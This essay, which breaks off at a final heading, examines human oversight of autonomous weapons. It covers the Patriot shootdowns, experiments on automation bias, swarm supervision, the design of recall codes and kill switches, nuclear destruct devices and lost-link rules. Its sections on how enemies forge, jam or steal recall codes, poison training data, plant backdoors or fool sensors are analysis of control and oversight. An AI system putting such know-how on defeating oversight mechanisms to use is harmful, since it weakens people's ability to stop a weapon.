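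### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. A person was involved in each decision to fire.

In March, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed. The Patriot could not fire without its operator's approval, but the operator accepted the software's identification and approved the launch. Both men in the Tornado died. A later US Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

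After that, the crews kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. To prepare for an attack, the operator switched the system from standby to ready. It was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre writes that the operator either did not know about the automatic mode or had forgotten what switching to ready would do. Army investigators never established why the interceptor headed for that aircraft.

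The Tornado might have survived if the operator had been more sceptical. The second operator believed there was still a decision to make about firing, and could not have worked out which mode the system was in through scepticism alone. The same confusion could defeat a recall. For example, a crew might press "hold" thinking that it cancelled the attack when it only delayed it.

The two aircraft shot down by mistake accounted for 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war. But such mistakes were rare relative to the opportunities for them, since 60 Patriot batteries were in the area while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. An operator could therefore see the system get it right many times, and learn to trust it, before it made a fatal error.

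Scharre nevertheless thinks people limited the damage, because they took back control once they realised something was wrong. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the first mistake until it ran out of missiles. This is a convincing argument for having a person who can stop a series of attacks, although human control did not save the first crew.

C-RAM, a later American system that protects bases from rockets and mortars, combines two safeguards. The software is barred from firing into the airspace around friendly aircraft, and a person checks each target before authorising an attack. In the border district, the munition's software already rules out strikes near mapped buildings, so a person watching could concentrate on the tents and buses that are not on the map.

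### Experiments on overruling a machine

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how easily advice from software can lead people to abandon a correct judgement. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, viewed a series of pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A 2022 version of the experiment provided a comparison group of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

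In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they knew more about AI to begin with and had done better in the practice rounds, so the experiment cannot prove it.

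Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading. It was calculated from roughly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Real crews sometimes reject correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, as Kahn and colleagues point out. A person who can override a machine in either direction, rather than only veto it, can add mistakes as well as prevent them.

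The West Point experiment prompted the cadets each time and required an answer, so it could not measure failures to notice a problem when the software raises no alarm. That is an important gap in its evidence about recall, because someone supervising a munition may have to notice such a problem unprompted. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) suggests why people might miss one. The researchers recorded brain activity while people worked in virtual-reality drone teams with an AI that gave them false suggestions. Those who resisted showed a strong signal over the front of the brain as they pressed the button, while those who gave in showed a much weaker one. The researchers conclude that the second group failed to register a conflict at all, rather than weighing the evidence badly. A brain signal is limited evidence for that conclusion, though it fits the first Patriot case well.

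### One supervisor and many drones

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, it divides the time a drone can work usefully between instructions by the time each instruction takes. A drone that needs 10 seconds of attention every minute gives a fan-out of six. This estimate is much less reassuring if several drones dive at the same moment, because the operator can't deal with them one at a time.

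In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how changes in the number of drones affect operators' workload. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from one to seven. In one study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from clip to clip. In the other, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, with much larger changes.

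Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, people did worse than with the same number of drones and no jump. When it fell by eight, they did slightly better. The participants were not soldiers, and noticing a missing coloured dot is a poor substitute for noticing a child walking towards a radar. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could detect a missing drone. Still, the result is a reason for caution about handing control from one crew to another, because an operator who suddenly receives eight more munitions may be least likely to notice a problem just after taking charge of them.

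Armies are already testing such arrangements. On 13 January 2026, at a military range in Florida, one operator directed three armed drones that hit three targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Auterion, which supplied the software, presented the test as a step towards attacks by large numbers of autonomous drones.

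Suppose that three munitions dive together from 1,000 metres at the SkyStriker's top speed, and people have just appeared beside all three targets. The operator has about 19.5 seconds to divert them. The operator looks at one screen at a time and, as before, needs four seconds to notice the danger and four to decide, then moves to the next screen. Each command takes one second to send, and each munition takes two seconds to swerve. The first munition is therefore clear after 11 seconds and the second after 19. The third would need 27 seconds, so it hits its target.

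The operator could save the third group of people by pressing one button that stopped every munition, but that would also cancel any attack that was still justified. Staggering the dives would allow a separate check of each target, although the second and third radar crews might hear the first explosion and switch off their radars.

Supervisors are also under pressure because software can propose actions for approval so quickly. In a US Air Force test, a program produced ten possible courses of action in about eight seconds, while human teams took 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some of the program's suggestions were not viable, so people still had to check them. In Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief, there can be more targets than any operator can review. An officer with a queue of new attacks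 to approve has little time to reconsider munitions already in the air.

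## Whether an off-switch gives the enemy a target

If a crew can recall a munition, the enemy might be able to recall it too. Officers have raised this objection to off-switches since the early Cold War. An off-switch here means any way for a person to abort, recall or disable a weapon after launch. If the officers are right, the enemy could defend its radars with a safeguard meant to protect civilians.

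### The case against a switch

Suppose that the munition over the border district turns away when it receives a coded radio message. The enemy could exploit this in several ways:

- *Forgery.* The enemy sends a false recall, and the munition leaves a radar that it should have destroyed.
- *Blocking.* The enemy drowns out a genuine recall, and the munition attacks although its crew have tried to stop it.
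- *Tracing.* The enemy locates whoever is transmitting, which may put the crew or the munition in danger.
- *Theft.* A spy or hacker obtains the codes, and the munition can no longer tell a false recall from a real one.

Theft is the most serious threat. If every munition accepts the same code, one stolen copy could stop the whole fleet. The side that launched the munitions might not learn of the theft in time, because an enemy with the code has good reason to save it for the largest attack. Years without a false recall are therefore little evidence that the code is secure. If the enemy used it during that attack, the friendly aircraft due to cross at 05:00 would fly over radars that their commanders had expected to destroy.

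An enemy could benefit from an off-switch without sending any signal. Vignard pointed out in a 2017 UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, that armed forces that suspect sabotage might ground a whole class of weapon while they investigate. A credible rumour of stolen codes could have the same effect.

The objection that an enemy could block the recall signal is weaker than the others. A crew whose signal is blocked is no worse off than a crew that never had a recall option, unless the munition aborts its attack whenever it loses contact. In that case, the enemy could stop it by jamming alone.

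### The quarrel over nuclear missiles

American generals made this argument about nuclear missiles long before anyone applied it to drones. Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to fit the same device to missiles meant for war because it feared that the Soviets might detonate them all in flight. One of its commanders, General Thomas Power, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes both details from a history by Eric Schlosser.

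The physicist Frankel argued for such a device in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon that either launched by accident. Nearly two decades later, the American government had deployed nothing that could do this. Frankel searched military and company archives for an official study of the idea and found none.

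In Frankel's design, satellites and radars would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was a mistake, the centre would send a destruct code by satellite, and the warheads would blow up in space. The government would tell the target country where to look, so it could see the explosion and hold its fire. Only people with the authority to order a launch could decide that a launch was unauthorised. At lower levels of command, separate groups would handle launches and destruction, so a rogue launch crew could not also control the switch.

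The Air Force and the Navy both thought in-flight destruct devices would help an adversary neutralise an American strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (February 1990). Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that a country trying to build a missile shield over the world could surely work out a secure link to its own missiles. The physicist Peter Zimmerman was more cautious and wanted to know whether engineers could build the device without compromising the system's security.

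Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were uneasy too, mainly because the destruct device would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. Even so, they slightly preferred a device that could undo a captain's decision after launch to an electronic lock that would prevent the captain from launching without a code from higher command.

An official review followed Nunn's pressure and reported in 1992. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from an American group that works on nuclear risks, says the review examined destruct devices for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and bombs, and identified five options. The government has released only a redacted version of the report, and its recommendations on these devices are not public. The Navy finished fitting coded locks to its ballistic-missile submarines in 1996 or 1997.

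Allen and Levin found in 2024 that the United States still could not recall or disarm a nuclear missile in flight. They want the next generation of land-based missiles to have this ability. In the defence act for 2022, Congress also ordered a new review of nuclear safeguards, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The generals' objection has prevailed for more than sixty years, but secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials found a flaw in the idea or preferred the existing risk.

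### Commands that an enemy cannot guess

Much of Frankel's paper concerns the security of the code, and the same methods would work for a loitering munition. The code would be a random number, with one copy in the missile and another at the control centre. Intercepting one random number would not help an enemy predict the next. Frankel would not send an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon", because an enemy who collected enough encrypted messages might learn to read them.

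A number of 32 binary digits has about four billion possible values. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, so the receiver must accept only a few attempts. Then

chance of guessing the code = attempts allowed ÷ possible codes

With 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the number is about one in 43 million. A modern system could use a much longer number and make guessing practically impossible.

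A recall code with a limit on attempts protects fairly well against forgery, but if false messages use up the attempts, the munition may reject the genuine recall that follows. Designers therefore have to choose between making recalls harder to forge and making them harder to block. A valid code also shows only that the sender has it, not that the sender obtained it honestly, has the authority to use it or is right to stop the mission.

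### Codes that last for one mission

If the crew load a new code before each flight, the enemy cannot stop a munition with a code from an earlier flight. Allen and Levin would go further and set the signals, the codes and the disabling procedure just before launch, so that an enemy who had studied the design would still not know how to disable the munition.

The recall codes for a mission must still be stored somewhere during that mission. The duty officer needs a copy, and so does anyone who might take over the munition during the flight. Giving the codes to more people makes a timely recall more likely, but it also gives a thief more places to look. Frankel accepted that a central store is especially dangerous, because a spy there might copy the codes for much of the arsenal.

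Frankel's remedy was to split each code among several centres, so that a thief at one would get only a fragment. Designers can also make any two of three fragments sufficient, so that the code can still be assembled if one centre goes out of action. Suppose each of three centres has a 2% chance of losing its fragment to a spy and a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed. The enemy then has about a 0.12% chance of getting at least two fragments, compared with 2% if a single centre holds the whole code. The officer has a 2.8% chance of being unable to assemble the code, compared with 10% for a single centre.

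These figures assume that the three centres fail independently. One dishonest technician who services all three, or one flaw in their shared software, would undo most of the gain. Splitting a code also takes time. Frankel was thinking of a missile with about 20 minutes left to fly, but an officer trying to save the people beside a radar may have seconds. A split code is therefore better suited to recalling a munition during its search than to aborting its dive.

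### Receivers that never transmit

A munition that only receives signals gives the enemy no transmission to track. Allen and Levin propose a one-way link of this kind for nuclear missiles, which currently carry no radio link. They think a very slow signal, about 50 bits per second, would be enough because an abort message is short.

The crew have to transmit the recall from somewhere, and the enemy may locate their transmitter. They can reduce this danger by sending the recall through a satellite or from a distant base, and by transmitting only when necessary. The enemy can still jam the weapon's receiver.

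A munition that transmits nothing also cannot confirm that it has turned away or send back pictures, so anyone who wants to recall it must learn about the tent from another source. This is tolerable for a Harpy, but it would make a Harop's camera useless to its operator. Frankel faced a similar problem with nuclear cruise missiles, whose launches early-warning satellites cannot see, and proposed a small transmitter on the missile that would announce the launch after a delay, to avoid revealing where it came from.

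### Switches that can only stop

At worst, an enemy who stole control of the weapon could steer it into a crowd or back at the people who launched it. Designers can prevent this use of the recall channel by limiting it to ending the mission. Whoever sends the code then cannot use it to choose a target, extend the search or fire.

The stop command must also have a safe result. If it makes the munition drop out of the sky, an enemy with the code can choose where the munition falls by choosing when to send the command. Frankel's scheme for cruise missiles suggests a better arrangement, in which the command makes the missile disarm itself and fly to an uninhabited place such as the open sea. If the planners fix that place before launch, the enemy cannot change it.

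A stop-only switch also works best when it is separate from the rest of the weapon. If the recall signal passes through the computer that selects targets, a fault in that computer may block the recall. A small independent circuit that cuts power to the fuze would be harder to corrupt, although it could not guide the munition to a disposal area. Even if the switch is isolated, an enemy who steals the code can use it to stop the munition from destroying the radar.

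Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* proposes the reverse arrangement, in which a weapon would stop working after a set date unless it received a coded signal renewing it. Stealing the code would be less useful to an enemy, who could use it only to keep the weapon working. But blocking the signal would be much more useful, because a weapon that missed its renewal would shut down.

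### Attacks that need no switch

Removing the off-switch does not make an autonomous weapon safe from interference, because Vignard lists ways to subvert one without a recall channel. An enemy can deceive its sensors, sometimes with changes that a person would not notice. Someone can tamper with the data used to train its target-recognition software, or with the data it receives in flight. A supplier may have left a backdoor in a component, deliberately or by mistake.

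Vignard illustrates the first of these with a self-driving car. If someone alters a stop sign in the right way, the car's software may classify it as a speed limit sign and the car may drive on, although the sign looks normal to a passenger. An enemy who found a similar weakness in a munition could make it ignore military radars. The enemy could also make it attack something else, which would be worse than a false recall.

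Weaknesses of this kind are common. In 2014 the Pentagon's director of testing reviewed American weapons and found significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems tested. Vignard also cites an estimate that flaws in computer systems last an average of ten months before anyone finds and repairs them. A flaw in one munition's software is probably present in every munition of the same model, so a fleet can share a weakness even if it has no recall code.

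Nuclear missiles are targets for cyberattack too, even though they have no off-switch. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) describes American plans to use cyberattacks against enemy missiles and their command systems, preferably before launch.

So a switch should be judged by how much it adds to dangers that already exist. A careless design adds a good deal because it gives an outsider a radio path into the weapon, while a narrow one adds less and may help contain other attacks. Vignard asks what could be done if someone found a security flaw in a weapon already loitering with little or no contact. The options are to repair its software remotely, recall it or shut it down, and all of them need some kind of link. Without one, the crew would have to let a munition they knew to be compromised keep searching for a target.

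The crew might also fail to recognise the attack. Vignard notes that software which learns can behave unexpectedly even when it works properly, so operators who get used to surprises lose one way of spotting sabotage.

### When a supplier holds the switch

Outsiders other than the enemy might also stop a weapon. Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service that the American company SpaceX owns. Reuters (2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Elon Musk told engineers to cut coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. The engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian surveillance drones lost their links, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did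 not specify any errors. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and Kherson.

Starlink was a communications service, not a switch inside a weapon, but losing it had a similar effect on a unit that depended on it. The case also shows that a supplier's decision can disable many systems at once without anyone breaking a code.

SpaceX later denied Starlink to the Russian side also. By the end of 2025 Russian forces were attaching Starlink terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine announced a "whitelist" so that only approved terminals would work. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that this soon weakened Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

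Weapons buyers have noticed the danger. In March 2025, after two American allies said they were reconsidering future fighter purchases, the Pentagon's F-35 office assured foreign customers that "there is no kill switch" in the aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2025). Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) argue in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that the United States could cripple exported jets without one. If a supplier withholds parts and software, a country that depends on them can gradually lose the use of its weapons, and encryption cannot prevent this.

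The Pentagon has raised a similar fear about one of its own suppliers, the AI company Anthropic. In a court filing described in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change how its model behaved during military operations. Anthropic replied in April 2026 that it had no kill switch and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

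Some people want suppliers to have this power. The Scientific American essay followed ISIS's capture of Mosul in 2014, when the group seized American equipment from three Iraqi army divisions. The essay considers giving a kill switch to the army that receives the weapons, the government that supplies them or the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto its use. It concedes that many buyers would go elsewhere if the supplier kept the switch.

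The armed force that launches an autonomous weapon should generate the recall codes itself, after delivery, and keep them. A supplier that never has the codes cannot use, leak or lose them, but it can still block a recall sent over its own satellites.

### A rule for deciding

Whether a switch is worth having depends on how often it would prevent harm and how often an enemy would misuse it. A simple rule compares the two. The switch pays when

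q × r × H > f × V + C

where

- *q* is the chance that a mission goes wrong in a way that a recall could correct
- *r* is the chance that the recall works
- *H* is the harm that a successful recall avoids
- *f* is the chance that an enemy uses the switch to stop a sound mission
- *V* is the value of the lost mission
- *C* is the cost of the switch per mission, including money, weight and training.

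Suppose one mission in a hundred goes wrong (*q* = 0.01) and a recall works 70% of the time (*r* = 0.7). Let the value of a successful mission be 1, measure harm in the same unit, and ignore the cost of the switch for now.

| Harm avoided (H) | Expected benefit per mission | Highest chance of a hostile abort (f) at which the switch breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 3.5% |
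| 20 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 70% |

If a bad strike does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the switch is worth having even if the enemy can stop two missions in three. If it does only five times as much (*H* = 5), the switch is a mistake once the enemy can stop more than one mission in 29, or about 3.5%. If the switch also lowers the value of each mission by 0.02, that threshold falls to 1.5%.

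The hard part is choosing a value for *H*. A commander thinking mainly about radars and munitions may choose 5, while a lawyer thinking about a family in a tent may choose 100 or refuse to choose. Much of the disagreement about off-switches is probably about this number, although officers and campaigners usually argue about hacking.

The figure of 70% also implies that a mission with no switch is no better than staying at home, because when *H* is 100 its expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals its whole value. The commander should therefore compare launching with a switch to not launching at all. If *H* is 200, the switch is better than no switch under the rule, no matter how often the enemy can abuse it, but the failed recalls alone would cause expected harm of 0.01 × 0.3 × 200 = 0.6. The mission is then worth launching only if the chance of a hostile abort is below about 40%.

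Only the extra danger counts towards *f*. If a decoy would have drawn the munition away from the radar anyway, the enemy gains nothing by sending a false recall.

Better security can lower *r* as well as *f*, because a stricter check may reject genuine commands. Suppose it cuts hostile aborts from 2% to 0.5% of missions but reduces the chance of a successful recall from 70% to 60%. Over 100 missions with *H* = 5, the net benefit of the switch rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With *H* = 100, it falls from 68 to 59.5. Reliable recall therefore matters more than preventing nearly all hostile aborts when a mistake would be terrible.

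A switch may also change how people behave. Frankel considered whether a president who could abort missiles in flight might "play chicken" with them, and thought it unlikely. The Scientific American essay warns that kill switches could encourage governments to export more weapons. A commander who expects to be able to recall a munition might approve a mission that would otherwise seem too risky. With *r* = 0.7, the switch stops reducing overall harm once commanders, because of it, approve missions that go wrong 3.3% of the time instead of 1%.

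### One code for a hundred munitions

The rule treats each mission separately, which is reasonable only if each munition has its own code. Suppose commanders launch 100 munitions against an air-defence network, *H* is 5 and the chance of a hostile abort is 1%. The switches bring a total benefit of 100 × 0.035 = 3.5. With separate codes, the enemy stops one munition on average, so the switches are clearly worthwhile.

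If all 100 munitions share one code, there is a 1% chance that the enemy stops all of them. The average loss is still one munition, but losing 100 together is much worse than losing them one at a time over several months, because the air defences would survive intact and aircraft might already be on their way. If losing all 100 at once is as bad as losing 1,000 separately, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, nearly three times the benefit. The shared switch would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft were below 0.35%.

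Sharing a code probably raises that chance as well, since an enemy will spend more to steal a code that stops 100 munitions than a code that stops one.

The best argument for a common code is that a crew could stop every munition quickly if a software fault affected them all, but separate codes can be sent quickly too. Frankel calculated that a satellite could send 50 different codes, six times each, within ten minutes with a transmitter of only 12 watts. A crew could have one button that sends every munition its own code. The list of codes would then need the strongest protection, and the designers could split it among several centres, as Frankel suggested.

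Separate codes don't help if every munition has the same faulty receiver. Vignard describes the dilemma this creates for armed forces. They want common standards so that their systems work together, but they are safer from a single flaw when the systems differ.

### Why the answer may differ for nuclear weapons

Nuclear missiles appear to pass the rule easily. Frankel thought that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch may have been about as likely as an authorised one. If so, *q* is around one half. The harm from a mistaken launch could also include the retaliation that follows.

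The generals objected mostly that an off-switch could weaken deterrence even when nobody launched a missile. Nuclear missiles are supposed to deter an attack by their existence, and if Soviet leaders had believed that they could detonate the whole American arsenal in flight, they might have been less afraid to strike first. A rule that counts harm per mission misses this, because the damage would come before any mission began. Soviet use of the switch would also be a shared failure across the whole arsenal. Even a very small chance of that might outweigh the benefit, and Frankel quotes the former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

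To meet that demand, Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently disable the destruct device. Once a president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre would send this code, even before the launch order if it chose, so that no stolen destruct code could stop the missiles. The president would then also be unable to stop them after launch. A rogue officer with the disable code could protect an unauthorised launch, which is a good reason for Frankel's suggestion that these codes stay high in the chain of command.

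A false recall of a loitering munition does far less harm than one of a nuclear missile, and the attackers can often launch a replacement. No country's survival depends on the enemy believing that a particular Harpy will get through. But the enemy gets many more chances to find a weakness. Armies may launch these munitions every night, some come down without exploding, and the enemy can take the wreckage apart, whereas a nuclear missile sits in a guarded silo or submarine for decades. A hostile abort is therefore probably more likely with conventional munitions.

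Nuclear forces have also relied on people who could refuse to fire when out of contact, but an autonomous munition has nobody aboard to refuse. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recalls the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact for two days during the Cuban Missile Crisis when American ships dropped practice depth charges around it. Moscow had authorised the submarine's officers in advance to use nuclear torpedoes without asking again. No recall could have reached them, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe the Americans were attacking and refused to consent.

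For the same reason, Frankel's disable code would be a poor choice for a munition that searches for hours. The code suits a decision that nobody will want to reverse, but the commander in the border district may have good reason to reverse the decision at 02:20, when the photograph of the tent arrives.

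## What the weapon does when no command can reach it

Suppose the enemy starts jamming the radio link over the border district at 02:15. The duty officer still sees the photograph of the tent and orders a recall at 02:30, but the command never arrives. The munition's next action depends on its lost-link rule, the behaviour that planners set in advance for a weapon that can no longer receive commands. The commander's order covers unreliable navigation but not a lost link, so the munition carries on and dives at 02:35.

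Planners should expect to lose contact with weapons often. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels advises American forces to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

### Four rules, and who gains from jamming

The munition first has to detect that it has lost the link. The crew can send a short coded signal every ten seconds while software on board counts the signals it misses. Suppose hills and ordinary interference block one signal in five, at random. If the software declared the link lost after three misses in a row, it would do so by mistake more than twice an hour. Waiting for six misses would reduce false alarms to about one every 54 hours, but the munition could still attack for up to a minute after real jamming began. Regular signals also help the enemy find the crew's transmitter.

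Once the software decides that the link has gone, planners have four basic options.

| Lost-link rule | What the munition does | Who gains when the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Keeps searching and attacks any radar that fits its limits | The enemy gains nothing, and people near the radar lose the protection of a recall |
| Hold | Circles and keeps searching, but does not attack | The radar crew, for as long as the jamming lasts |
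| Return | Flies back to a set place | The radar crew, although the attacker may keep the weapon |
| Self-neutralise | Disarms itself and comes down in a disposal area | The radar crew most of all, because the attacker also loses the munition |

Carrying on after losing contact has military advantages. The War Zone points out that a drone which needs no operator is harder for the enemy to detect because it gives off no communications signals. Matthew Corbett's article in Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) applies the army's idea of "commander's intent" to machines that lose contact. Officers tell subordinates what a mission is for so that they can continue sensibly without new orders. But a subordinate who sees a tent beside the radar can work out that the commander would not want the attack, whereas a munition can do so only if its software recognises tents.

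Holding works well if the link soon returns, but it uses up fuel, so the planners need a second rule for when little is left. Holding may also give the enemy all the delay it needs, since a radar that survives until 05:00 can threaten the friendly aircraft. Returning suits reusable drones that can still navigate, but if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well, the drone may not find its way back.

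Planners can also put these rules in sequence. As with off-switches, carrying on is worthwhile only while the chance of a bad strike, multiplied by the harm it would do, is less than the value of the mission. If a bad strike does 20 times as much harm as a successful mission does good, the munition should stop attacking once the chance of a bad strike reaches 5%. If that chance is 1% just after somebody checks the district and rises by one percentage point every half hour, the munition may carry on until two hours after the last check. If a bad strike does 100 times as much harm, the limit is 1%, so the munition should stop attacking as soon as it loses the link.

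### A safe zone for anyone with a jammer

The usual military objection to a rule that weapons stand down when they lose their link is that the enemy will find out about it. A radar crew who know that the munition overhead cannot attack without a link will jam the link and keep their radar on, so the attacker can't even frighten them into switching it off. Jamming doesn't require a stolen code, as forging a recall would, and the enemy can also protect other radars by moving them within range of the same jammer.

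Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, answers the objection in an essay that the Modern War Institute published on 19 August 2026. He argues that the enemy will attack the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full authority does not defeat those attacks but simply permits it to act despite uncertainty.

Oktenli would have the software withdraw a permission as soon as the evidence behind it fails, and restore it only after the evidence has stayed good for a while. The weapon would lose only the affected permissions, so it could still navigate, watch, track a target, change position, relay data or return to a set area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them, while other kinds would need fresh confirmation from outside.

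This is a good answer to anyone who thinks jamming is a reason to relax the rules, but the safe zone remains, because a munition that only tracks a radar leaves it intact. The attacker has to remove the protection some other way, for example by locating the jammer from its transmissions and bombing it. Until that works, protecting the family means that some radars survive. A commander might reasonably reject that trade-off over open sea, where there are few families to protect, and accept it over farmland.

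Oktenli's scheme also leaves the planners who write the rules to decide whether the munition may attack without a working command link. Jamming the link does not necessarily make the munition's picture of the radar any worse. If planners decide that a clear picture is enough, the munition could follow the whole scheme and still attack when nobody can recall it. To protect the family in the tent, they would have to make a working link a condition for attacking.

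### A link that flickers back

Oktenli's main example is a loitering munition that loses its link and then seems to recover. The sequence below follows Oktenli's example, with invented times.

At 02:31:00 jamming cuts the munition's datalink, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and decoys disrupt its target tracking. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Thirty seconds later the jamming pauses. The munition gets one clean position fix, the target track steadies and the datalink comes back. If the software restores permission as soon as the readings cross back over the same threshold, the munition can dive at 02:31:33, after only three seconds of good data. The officer's recall would have had only those three seconds to get through.

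The jamming may then return, and the munition may gain and lose permission several times in a few minutes. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping." A thermostat that switched a heater on and off at exactly 20 degrees would have the same problem, so it might switch the heater on at 19 and off at 21 instead. The munition needs a similar gap, so that it takes stronger evidence to regain permission than to keep it.

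If a munition lacks such a gap, an enemy could influence when it is allowed to attack by pausing the jamming at chosen moments, perhaps just as the munition passes over a decoy.

The proposal has four parts. Planners list the evidence the weapon needs before each action, and require more for attacking than for navigating. They write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it. They tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so a munition that switches to a different radar signal cannot use the permission it regained for the first. Finally, testers jam the weapon intermittently and plot its permissions over time. Oktenli notes that the Pentagon already requires tests under electronic attack but does not explicitly require a record of what the weapon was permitted to do at each moment.

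Slow recovery also creates a weakness that the essay does not work through. Suppose a one-second interruption removes permission and 30 seconds of clean signals restore it. An enemy who jams for one second in every 25 then blocks the munition's attacks all night while transmitting only 4% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, so the enemy might protect an area this way with little expense or risk of being located.

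Under his rules, fresh input from an operator can also restore permission, and a coded message easily fits into a gap of 24 seconds. The officer would still need recent information about the district, or the message would authorise the munition to act on a picture that nobody had checked. Oktenli does not propose one recovery time for every weapon. A ship's defences under missile attack cannot wait 30 seconds, whereas a munition searching near farmhouses usually can.

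### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises most of the revision but welcomes the reference to area, since the 2012 rule mentioned only time.

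The munition's approval expires at 03:00, when its hour is up. If the link works, the duty officer can renew the approval. If the enemy is jamming the link, no operator input can arrive, so the munition has to stop. At 02:35, however, the munition is still inside its rectangle and its hour. This rule does not prevent an attack then, even with the link down, unless the commander had made a working link one of the limits.

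The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not start choosing their own targets if they lost communications. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review by senior officials only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it lost contact would therefore normally need that review, but the directive does not forbid the design.

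The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designers to minimise "failure," and lists jamming and degraded communications among its causes. A new clause adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets," so the Pentagon accepts some risk in exchange for a weapon that works. Human Rights Watch replies that never attacking may be the right answer for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or that targets people.

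The directive also commits the Pentagon to AI that people can "disengage or deactivate" if it behaves in unintended ways. If the communications link is down, nobody can do this from the ground, so the weapon would need an automatic way to detect such behavior and stop it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

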